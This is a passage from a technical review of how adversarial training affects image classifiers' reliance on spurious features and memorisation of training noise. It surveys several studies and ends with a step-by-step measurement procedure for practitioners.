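| Half from each, equal strength | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Half from each, shortcut three times as strong | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
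| Shortcut only, three times as strong | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Under an ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack, the attacker has a fixed budget to divide among the features, so the model benefits from spreading its weight, even onto a shortcut that is no stronger than the true feature. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by the full radius at once. Against this attacker, spreading the weight helps only if the shortcut is stronger and needs less weight for the same output.

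Moayeri and colleagues found this pattern in a model with two true and three spurious features. They measured reliance as the share of the squared weights on spurious features. This share rose with the radius for ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, but for ℓ∞ attacks it rose only after they scaled up the spurious features. Their measure understates reliance on strong shortcuts, for the same reason that U includes the factor α^q. In the third row of the table, the shortcut supplies half the output but has only a tenth of the squared weight.

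In this theory, adversarial training can increase reliance on spurious features but can't reduce it, because ordinary training already puts no weight on them. This follows from assuming unlimited data and a label that depends only on the true features, apart from noise.

### Conditions under which reliance falls

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, start from a classifier that already uses the shortcut. Their data have one true feature and one shortcut, both with Gaussian noise. They call a feature more separable if its two values are further apart relative to the noise. To simplify the analysis, they train a linear classifier on clean data, use it once to perturb all the examples, and train a second classifier on the perturbed examples. They then compare the two classifiers on clean data in which the shortcut is uninformative.

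The outcome depends on the norm, the agreement rate and the separability of the features:

- Both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations can increase reliance on the shortcut when the agreement rate is high and the shortcut is more separable than the true feature.
- ℓ∞ perturbations reduce reliance over a wide range of separabilities when the agreement rate is moderate.
- At high agreement rates, ℓ∞ perturbations can still reduce reliance if the true feature is the more separable one.

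The perturbations in this analysis are too small to erase either feature, with a radius of 0.01 against average feature values between 0.5 and 3. Reliance on the features shifts because the perturbations reduce one by a larger proportion than the other.

Suppose both features have strength 1 and unit noise, and the agreement rate is 75%, so the shortcut averages 0.5. The clean classifier gives the shortcut 0.28 times the weight of the true feature. An ℓ∞ perturbation of radius 0.01 lowers both averages by 0.01, which is 1% of the true feature's average and 2% of the shortcut's, so a classifier trained against it relies less on the shortcut. An ℓ2 perturbation of the same radius is proportional to the weights, so it lowers the true feature's average by about 0.96% and the shortcut's by 0.54%, and reliance on the shortcut rises. These percentages are only a rough guide, and they can mislead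 when they are close to each other.

Standard adversarial training, which perturbs the examples again at every step, gave a similar pattern in experiments on two-dimensional synthetic data. Wang, Pan and Wang did not test deep networks or photographs, where separability is hard to measure.

### Backgrounds in photographs

Most of the evidence from real images comes from Moayeri and colleagues, who compared ordinary ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks with 20 adversarially trained versions, all trained on ImageNet. Ten of these versions were trained against ℓ2 attacks with radii from 0.25 to 5, and the other ten against ℓ∞ attacks with radii from 0.5/255 to 8/255.

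Two of the tests place objects on new backgrounds. ImageNet-9 compares a model's accuracy when the background comes from the same class as the object with its accuracy when the background is random. Waterbirds combines pictures of land and water birds with land and water backgrounds, which match the bird in 95% of training images. A larger drop in accuracy when the background doesn't match indicates that the model relies more on the background.

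| Test | ℓ2-trained networks with a larger drop than the ordinary network | ℓ∞-trained networks with a larger drop |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Random backgrounds caused a relative drop in ImageNet-9 accuracy of 18.9% for the ResNet-50 trained at an ℓ2 radius of 5, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary network. The ℓ2 results are consistent, but the ℓ∞ results are close to what chance would give. With a larger architecture, some ℓ∞-trained networks had smaller drops than the ordinary one, which Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge their theory doesn't explain. A possible reason is that ℓ∞ perturbations can reduce reliance on a shortcut, as the 2026 analysis allows.

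Adversarially trained networks lost accuracy on ImageNet-C, which adds blur and other corruptions to both the object and the background, roughly in proportion to their lower accuracy on ordinary images. They lost more than that on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and settings. The larger loss is consistent with greater reliance on backgrounds, but ObjectNet also changes rotation and viewpoint, so backgrounds may not be the only cause.

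Adversarial training also made the networks worse at recognising objects, which complicates the comparison. The ResNet-50 trained at ℓ2 radius 5 classified 56.1% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly, compared with 75.8% for the normally trained version. On Waterbirds, Moayeri and colleagues retrained only the last layer. If adversarial training on ImageNet had removed the fine details that distinguish bird species, the last layer could have used little besides the background. That would still fit the idea that attacks suppress weak features, but nobody measured how strong the bird and background features were relative to the radius.

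Another of their experiments used a shortcut of known strength. They tinted CIFAR-10 images by raising one colour channel by 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 1, about eight times the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Red mostly marked five of the classes and green the other five. The more reliably the tint matched the class, the more accurate the networks were under attack on similarly tinted images, and the gain was up to four times as large as on clean images. A strong shortcut can make a network more robust as long as the correlation holds, so adversarial training might favour it. But these networks had only ordinary training, so the experiment doesn't show that adversarial training would increase their reliance on the tint.

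## Measuring feature learning in real networks

Moayeri and colleagues added the tint themselves, so they knew exactly what it looked like. Nobody can compute U or V_i for a network trained on ordinary photographs, because the formulas require w* and the noise patches as vectors, and these are unknown. Researchers have tried several substitutes. The patch model is a good place to test them, because U and V_i are known there and a useful substitute should agree with those values.

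### Scoring a network on one kind of feature

Li and Li propose a measure called feature learning accuracy in their paper on robust and non-robust features. In their model, a few patches of each input hold the robust feature u and the rest hold the non-robust feature v. Replacing v with zeros leaves u as the only clue to the class, and the network's accuracy on these inputs is its feature learning accuracy for u. Replacing u with zeros instead gives the accuracy for v. The measure needs only the network's outputs, so it works for any classifier. It stands in for U, with one value for each kind of feature. It has no counterpart to V_i, because all examples of a class share both features.

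Accuracy can mislead because it depends only on which class gets the largest output. In the earlier simulation, ordinary training left the leading neuron with an alignment of about 0.05 with u and 1 with v. If v and all noise are absent, a patch with u at strength 2 produces a response of 0.1, which adds only 0.001 to the output. That is enough to put the right class first, so the network would score 100% on a feature it has hardly learned. With the simulation's noise, each of the 16 patches produces a random response of about the same size, and the score would be not much above 50%. Recording the outputs as well as the accuracy helps avoid this problem.

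Photographs have no feature patches to delete, so Li and Li rebuild the images instead. They take a trained network and write G(X) for its internal representation of an image X. They then search for a new image X̂ that minimises

‖G(X̂) − G(X)‖

The rebuilt image keeps the label of X but should reproduce only what the network responds to. Li and Li call the rebuilt images non-robust if G comes from an ordinarily trained network, and robust if it comes from an adversarially trained one. They then trained networks both ways and tracked their accuracy on both sets of images.

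| Dataset | Network | ℓ∞ radius | Length of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ResNet-18 | 0.3 | 30 iterations |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-34-10 | 8/255 | 200 iterations |
| SVHN | WideResNet-34-10 | 8/255 | 200 iterations |

On all three datasets, ordinary training mainly raised accuracy on the non-robust images. Adversarial training held this accuracy down and raised accuracy on the robust images. Li and Li present these results as curves and give no numbers in the text.

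The argument is partly circular. The "robust" images contain whatever features an adversarially trained network responds to, so another network trained with the same attack on the same data should recognise them well, whatever those features are. If adversarial training made networks rely on bold backgrounds, for example, the rebuilt images would contain bold backgrounds, and the curves could look the same.

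Rebuilding can also mix the two features. Suppose G is one neuron's response to each patch, before the activation function, and the search starts from a blank patch. The search can then change the patch only along the neuron's weight vector. An adversarially trained neuron with weights u + 0.1v turns the patch 2u, which contains no v, into about 1.98u + 0.2v. An ordinarily trained neuron with weights 0.05u + v responds to the rebuilt patch with about 0.3, and two-thirds of that comes from the added v. The ordinarily trained neuron's score on the robust images would therefore exaggerate how much of u it has learned.

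One way to avoid this circularity is to train a new network on the robust images alone, without attacking it during training, and then attack it. If it resists the attack, the images must contain robust features. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who introduced this way of rebuilding images in 2019, ran this test on CIFAR-10 and found that the new network was somewhat robust.

### Comparing weights before and after adversarial training

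Allen-Zhu and Li look at the weights directly. They compare each neuron's weight vector at random initialisation, after ordinary training, and after further adversarial training. Their measure is the absolute cosine,

|⟨w, w′⟩| / (‖w‖·‖w′‖)

which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for orthogonal ones. If adversarial training only purifies existing features, the cosine between the ordinary and the adversarial weights should be large for most neurons, say above 0.8. Cosines with the initial weights, and between different neurons, should be small, say below 0.2.

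Allen-Zhu and Li report this pattern for AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and for ResNet-34, both on CIFAR-10. Before adversarial training, the ResNet-34 networks had over 80% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy. Afterwards they had over 65% clean accuracy and over 42% robust accuracy against an ℓ2 attack, although most weight vectors had turned only slightly.

Features in a deep layer depend on all the layers before it, so Allen-Zhu and Li studied the ResNet one layer at a time:

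1. Train the whole network adversarially for 50 passes through the data.
2. Freeze all layers before the chosen one and give the chosen layer and all later ones new random weights.
3. Train these layers in the ordinary way for 50 passes.
4. Train them adversarially until the network is as accurate as it was after step 1, which usually takes fewer than 50 passes.

After step 3, robust accuracy was still 0%, even though the frozen layers came from a robust network. Robust early layers evidently don't stop later layers from learning something fragile.

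Starting from the ordinary weights and stopping early in step 4 both make high cosines more likely. Allen-Zhu and Li stop early because neurons can drift and even swap places if training continues, which would lower the cosine even if the network as a whole kept the same features. But the result then depends on when training stops. A control run that repeats step 4 with ordinary training would show how much of the similarity is due to the short run.

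The thresholds also depend on the layer. A filter in the first layer of ResNet-34 has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights, and two random vectors of that length typically have a cosine of about 0.19. In AlexNet's first layer, which has 363 weights per filter, the typical value is 0.05. A cosine of 0.2 is therefore about what chance would produce in ResNet-34's first layer, but clearly above chance in AlexNet's.

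The cosine measures how far a neuron has turned but not in which direction, so it can't replace either U or V_i. Suppose a neuron in the patch model has alignment 0.6 with w*, so it responds to a signal of strength 2 with 1.2. It then memorises a noise patch of length 10, and its response to that patch becomes 1. This adds a component of length only 0.1 to the weights, so the cosine between the old and new weights is 0.99 even though the neuron has completely memorised a training example.

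Another of Allen-Zhu and Li's tests concerns the direction. They rebuilt 100 images as combinations of a layer's features, using Lasso, a regression method that favours solutions with few non-zero coefficients. Rebuilding an image took fewer features when they came from an adversarially trained network. In AlexNet's first layer, about 4% of these features were enough on average. Rebuilding perturbations made to fool an ordinary network took many features, while rebuilding those made to fool an adversarially trained network took few. This is expected if ordinary training leaves a dense mixture in the weights. However, they rebuilt the perturbations using features from an adversarially trained network, which could make that network's own perturbations look simpler.

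### Loss around training and test images

V_i is large when a network resists an attack on a training example through that example's own noise. In their paper on robust overfitting, Li and Li look for traces of this in the loss around each image. They use two measures:

- the largest increase in loss that any change within a given radius can cause
- the largest gradient of the loss anywhere within that radius, measured as the sum of the absolute derivatives with respect to all pixels

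The sum of absolute derivatives is the natural choice for ℓ∞ attacks, because changing every pixel by a small amount ε in the worst direction raises the loss by about ε times this sum. A search can miss the worst point, so measured values of both are lower bounds.

Li and Li trained a small convolutional network on MNIST at radius 0.1 and a ResNet on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, then computed both measures on the training images for a range of radii. The loss was flat within the training radius and rose sharply beyond it. They conclude that the networks behave like their theoretical construction for memorising, which surrounds every training example with a small region of constant label.

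But a network that has memorised nothing can show the same pattern. One example is a cubic network in the patch model with V_i = 0 and a clean signal part of 40, under an attack that shrinks the signal by δ.

| δ/α | Signal part under attack | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0.000 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.007 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| 1.2 | −0.32 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | −5 | 5.0 |

If the training radius was δ/α = 0.5, the loss is flat inside it and steep outside. The loss values are the same on new examples, so there is no overfitting.

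Comparing training and test images is more informative. As training on CIFAR-10 continued, the gradient measure fell on training images within the training radius but rose on test images. In the patch model, memorised noise can cause this difference. The loss gradient is the output gradient multiplied by the slope of the loss. With a signal part of 5 and an attack that removes 95% of the signal, this slope is about ½ on a new example but only 0.007 on a training example with V_i = 5. If V_i were zero, the slope would be about ½ on both.

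These curves are less independent evidence than they may seem, because they largely reflect robust overfitting. Any network that shows robust overfitting has larger margins under attack on training images than on new ones, so its loss has a smaller slope on the training images, whatever caused the overfitting.

Flatness should also be interpreted alongside accuracy, because a network that ignores its input is perfectly flat everywhere. The small MNIST networks that predicted the same digit for every image would therefore have scored very well on both measures of flatness.

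Li and Li also prove a bound that connects the gradient measure to robust overfitting. With high probability, the attacked loss on new data is at most the attacked training loss plus a term proportional to

N^(−1/(D+2)) · (average of the largest gradient around new inputs)

where N is the number of training examples and D the number of values in an input. For CIFAR-10, with N = 50,000 and D = 3,072, the first factor is 0.996. Halving it would take about 10^930 images. The bound therefore can't account for the large benefit of extra training data in practice. On CIFAR-10, the robust gap grew together with the gradient measure around new images. Since both increase over the course of training, this doesn't show that steeper gradients cause the gap.

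### Noise that the experimenter adds

The most direct way to measure V_i is to add noise whose exact form is known. In *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, Bombari and Mondelli (2024) surrounded each training image with a different border of random noise. After training, they replaced the image with zeros, kept the border, and checked whether the network still gave the label of the missing image. They call the share of correct answers the spurious accuracy. Because the border is unrelated to the label, a score above chance means the network has memorised which border came with which label.

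In the patch model, blanking the signal patch leaves a margin of exactly V_i, so spurious accuracy is the share of training examples with a positive V_i. A network that has memorised every example scores 100%, and one that uses only the signal scores about 50%. The score doesn't distinguish a V_i of 0.01 from a V_i of 1, but the average margin on the blanked inputs does.

Bombari and Mondelli found that spurious accuracy fell and test accuracy rose as the number of training images increased. Their experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, with fully connected networks, a small convolutional network and two ResNets. They used only ordinary training, so their results don't show whether adversarial training increases memorisation, but the same method could be used to test this.

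Their theory explains the trend for simpler models, of the form f(z) = ⟨φ(z), θ⟩. The feature map φ is fixed in advance, and training adjusts only θ until the model fits every label exactly. Let z₁ be a training input, and let z₁ˢ be an input that shares only its spurious part, such as the border. Their feature alignment is

F(z₁ˢ, z₁) = ⟨φ(z₁ˢ), P·φ(z₁)⟩ / ‖P·φ(z₁)‖²

where P removes everything that is a combination of the other training inputs' features. What remains, P·φ(z₁), is the part of z₁ that is new to the model. F is 1 if the two inputs are identical, and 0 if z₁ˢ contains none of what is new in z₁.

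Bombari and Mondelli prove that training on z₁ changes the model's output on z₁ˢ by F times as much as its output on z₁:

change on z₁ˢ = F(z₁ˢ, z₁) · (label of z₁ − prediction for z₁ without training on it)

The term in brackets is the error the model would have made on z₁ if z₁ had been a new example. If the model could already predict the label correctly, there is nothing left to memorise.

We can see what each factor contributes by applying this to a linear model on patch data, where φ(z) = z. Suppose there are 20 training examples with labels +1 and −1, and the noise patches have length 100 and are nearly orthogonal. Let z₁ˢ be z₁ with the signal blanked out.

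| Signal-to-noise ratio | Feature alignment | Error on z₁ without training on it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

Computing the weights directly and applying them to the noise of z₁ gives the same values as the last column, so the product is the linear counterpart of V_i. Feature alignment alone is not the counterpart, because it is almost the same in both rows while the memorised response differs more than tenfold. Feature alignment is high in both rows because the other examples already contain the signal, so nearly everything new in z₁ is noise.

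In their conclusion, Bombari and Mondelli describe memorisation as proportional to the generalisation error. What they derive is an upper bound. The covariance between the output on z₁ˢ and the label of z₁ is at most

γ · √R · (standard deviation of the labels)

where γ is the typical feature alignment and R is the average squared error on new data. A model with a large error could thus memorise less than the bound allows, and the bound grows only with the square root of R. Squared error can also be large when every prediction has the right sign. In the second row of the table, with noise patches of dimension 10,000, the model classifies practically all new examples correctly, yet more than half of its output on a training example comes from memorised noise.

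The theorems cover random-features models, which are two-layer networks whose first layer keeps its random initial weights, and neural tangent kernel models, which are linear approximations of networks around their initial weights. For the kernel model, γ depends on the activation function and on the share h of the input that is spurious. If the derivative of the activation function is a constant plus a single Hermite polynomial of degree l, then γ = h^(l+1). For h = 0.5, this is 0.25 for degree 1 and 0.004 for degree 7. In the experiments with kernel models, the higher-degree activation function did lead to lower spurious accuracy on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

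The features are fixed in both kinds of model, so no neuron can turn towards w*. The formula for γ therefore doesn't apply to networks that learn their features, although the experiments with trained networks show a similar overall trend. The border is also an unusual kind of noise. It was 10 pixels wide around an MNIST digit, which made it about two-thirds of the input, and it may be easier or harder for a network to memorise than a natural background, such as the leaves behind a cat.

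### Random labels under attack

A network can fit random labels only by memorising individual examples, so training on them tests memorisation without changing the images. In 2021, *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* applied this test to adversarial training. It found that networks have enough capacity to fit adversarially perturbed images with completely random labels. TRADES achieved this, but plain PGD adversarial training failed to converge, which the paper attributes to unstable gradients.

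In Li and Li's theorem on robust overfitting, memorised noise withstands only attacks that leave the noise patches alone. This is a difficulty because the PGD attack on real images can change every pixel. The success of TRADES shows that networks can still memorise in a way that withstands PGD, so photographs must contain individual details that an attack of the usual size can't erase.

The failure of plain PGD training is harder to interpret. If a network doesn't fit random labels, its V_i may be small because it can't memorise the images or because the optimisation broke down. Fitting random labels also shows only that a network can memorise when it has no alternative, and the same network may not need to memorise anything when the labels are correct.

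Later experiments therefore changed only some of the labels, as Lee and Chung did when they tested whether their networks memorised unlearnable images. In the patch model, changing a few labels gives a rough lower limit on V_i, because a network can fit a wrong label only if V_i exceeds the whole signal part. The limit applies only to the mislabelled examples, since correctly labelled ones may need no memorisation.

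### Tracing predictions to regions of training images

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) describes a method that estimates which region of which training image was responsible for a given prediction. This could in principle separate signal from noise without adding anything to the data. A prediction that depends on cats' whiskers in many training images would indicate a large U. If the prediction for a training image depends mostly on that image's own background, that would indicate a large V_i.

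The method first computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights for a training image and a test image, then takes the cosine between the two gradients. A positive cosine means that a small training step on the training image would also lower the loss on the test image. The method then differentiates the cosine with respect to the training image's pixels to map the regions that influence it most.

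Bacha and George tried it with a ResNet-18 on Pascal VOC, a dataset of photographs of everyday objects. For a training photograph with both a person and a dog, the map highlighted the person when the test image showed a person, and the dog when it showed a dog. They also report that retraining with parts of the training images masked supports the maps, and that the method revealed shortcuts that standard attribution methods missed.

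In one example with a known answer, a linear model has to learn y = x₁ + x₂. Every training point has x₂ = 0 except the last, (0, c), so only that point contains any information about x₂. For a test point (0, t), an exact breakdown of the prediction correctly assigns all of it to the second coordinate of that last training point.

The same breakdown works on patch data. In the linear model with 20 examples and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, 20/21 of the output on a training example comes from the signal patches of all 20 examples, and 1/21 comes from the example's own noise. These two contributions are the linear versions of the signal part and V_i, respectively.

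On images, Bacha and George map how sensitive a gradient similarity is to each pixel, instead of computing this exact breakdown. That sensitivity may differ from how much each pixel contributed to what the network learned, so the linear example supports their idea more than their algorithm. They also cite earlier findings that some attribution maps look much the same after the network's weights or training labels are randomised. A sensible control is to compute the maps for a network trained on random labels too. If those maps still highlight whiskers, the maps don't show what the network has learned.

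### A procedure for practitioners

None of these methods measures both U and V_i in a photograph, but a combination of them can give a reasonable picture. Someone who wants to know whether adversarial training has made an image classifier memorise more could proceed as follows:

1. **Test the code on patch data.** Train a small network on artificial data with the same training code, compute U and V_i exactly, and check that the measures below rank networks in the right order.
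2. **Train matched networks.** Train several networks with and several without the attack, using the same architecture and data. Save each one at its peak robust accuracy on held-out images and at the end of training.
3. **Compare margins.** Record each image's margin, clean and attacked, for training images and new ones. In the patch model, the difference between the average clean margins equals the average V_i. Look at the whole distribution too, since a few memorised images hardly affect an average.
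4. **Add known noise.** Retrain with a different noise border around every image. Then show the network the borders without the images, and measure spurious accuracy and margins. Use borders that were not in the training set as a baseline. Repeat this with noise well above and well below the attack radius, because the attack may erase weak noise.
5. **Add a known shortcut.** Retrain with a tint that matches the class in 90% of images, for example, and compare margins on images where the tint agrees and disagrees with the class.
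6. **Change a few labels.** Give about 1% of the training images random labels and check how many of these the network fits, with and without an attack.
7. **Rebuild images last.** Compute feature learning accuracy with images rebuilt from several networks that differ in architecture and attack radius. A result that holds for only one source network probably says more about that network than about the features.

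The required sample sizes are manageable. With ten equally common classes and 5,000 borders, chance performance is 10% with a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, so a spurious accuracy of 12% would be clear evidence of memorisation. Differences between training runs add more uncertainty than sampling error does, so step 2 uses several networks of each kind.

Steps 4 to 6 measure how the network responds to noise, shortcuts and labels that the experimenter has added, and it may respond differently to natural backgrounds. The additions also change the training problem. A network might memorise borders only because they are there, or the borders might leave it less capacity to memorise the original backgrounds. Step 3 uses unaltered images, but a gap between training and test margins doesn't show which details the network has memorised. If attacked margins are much lower on new images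 than on training images, the cause could be memorised noise that an attacker exploits, a true feature that the attack nearly erases, or both. Separating these causes would require knowing which part of each photograph is the signal.
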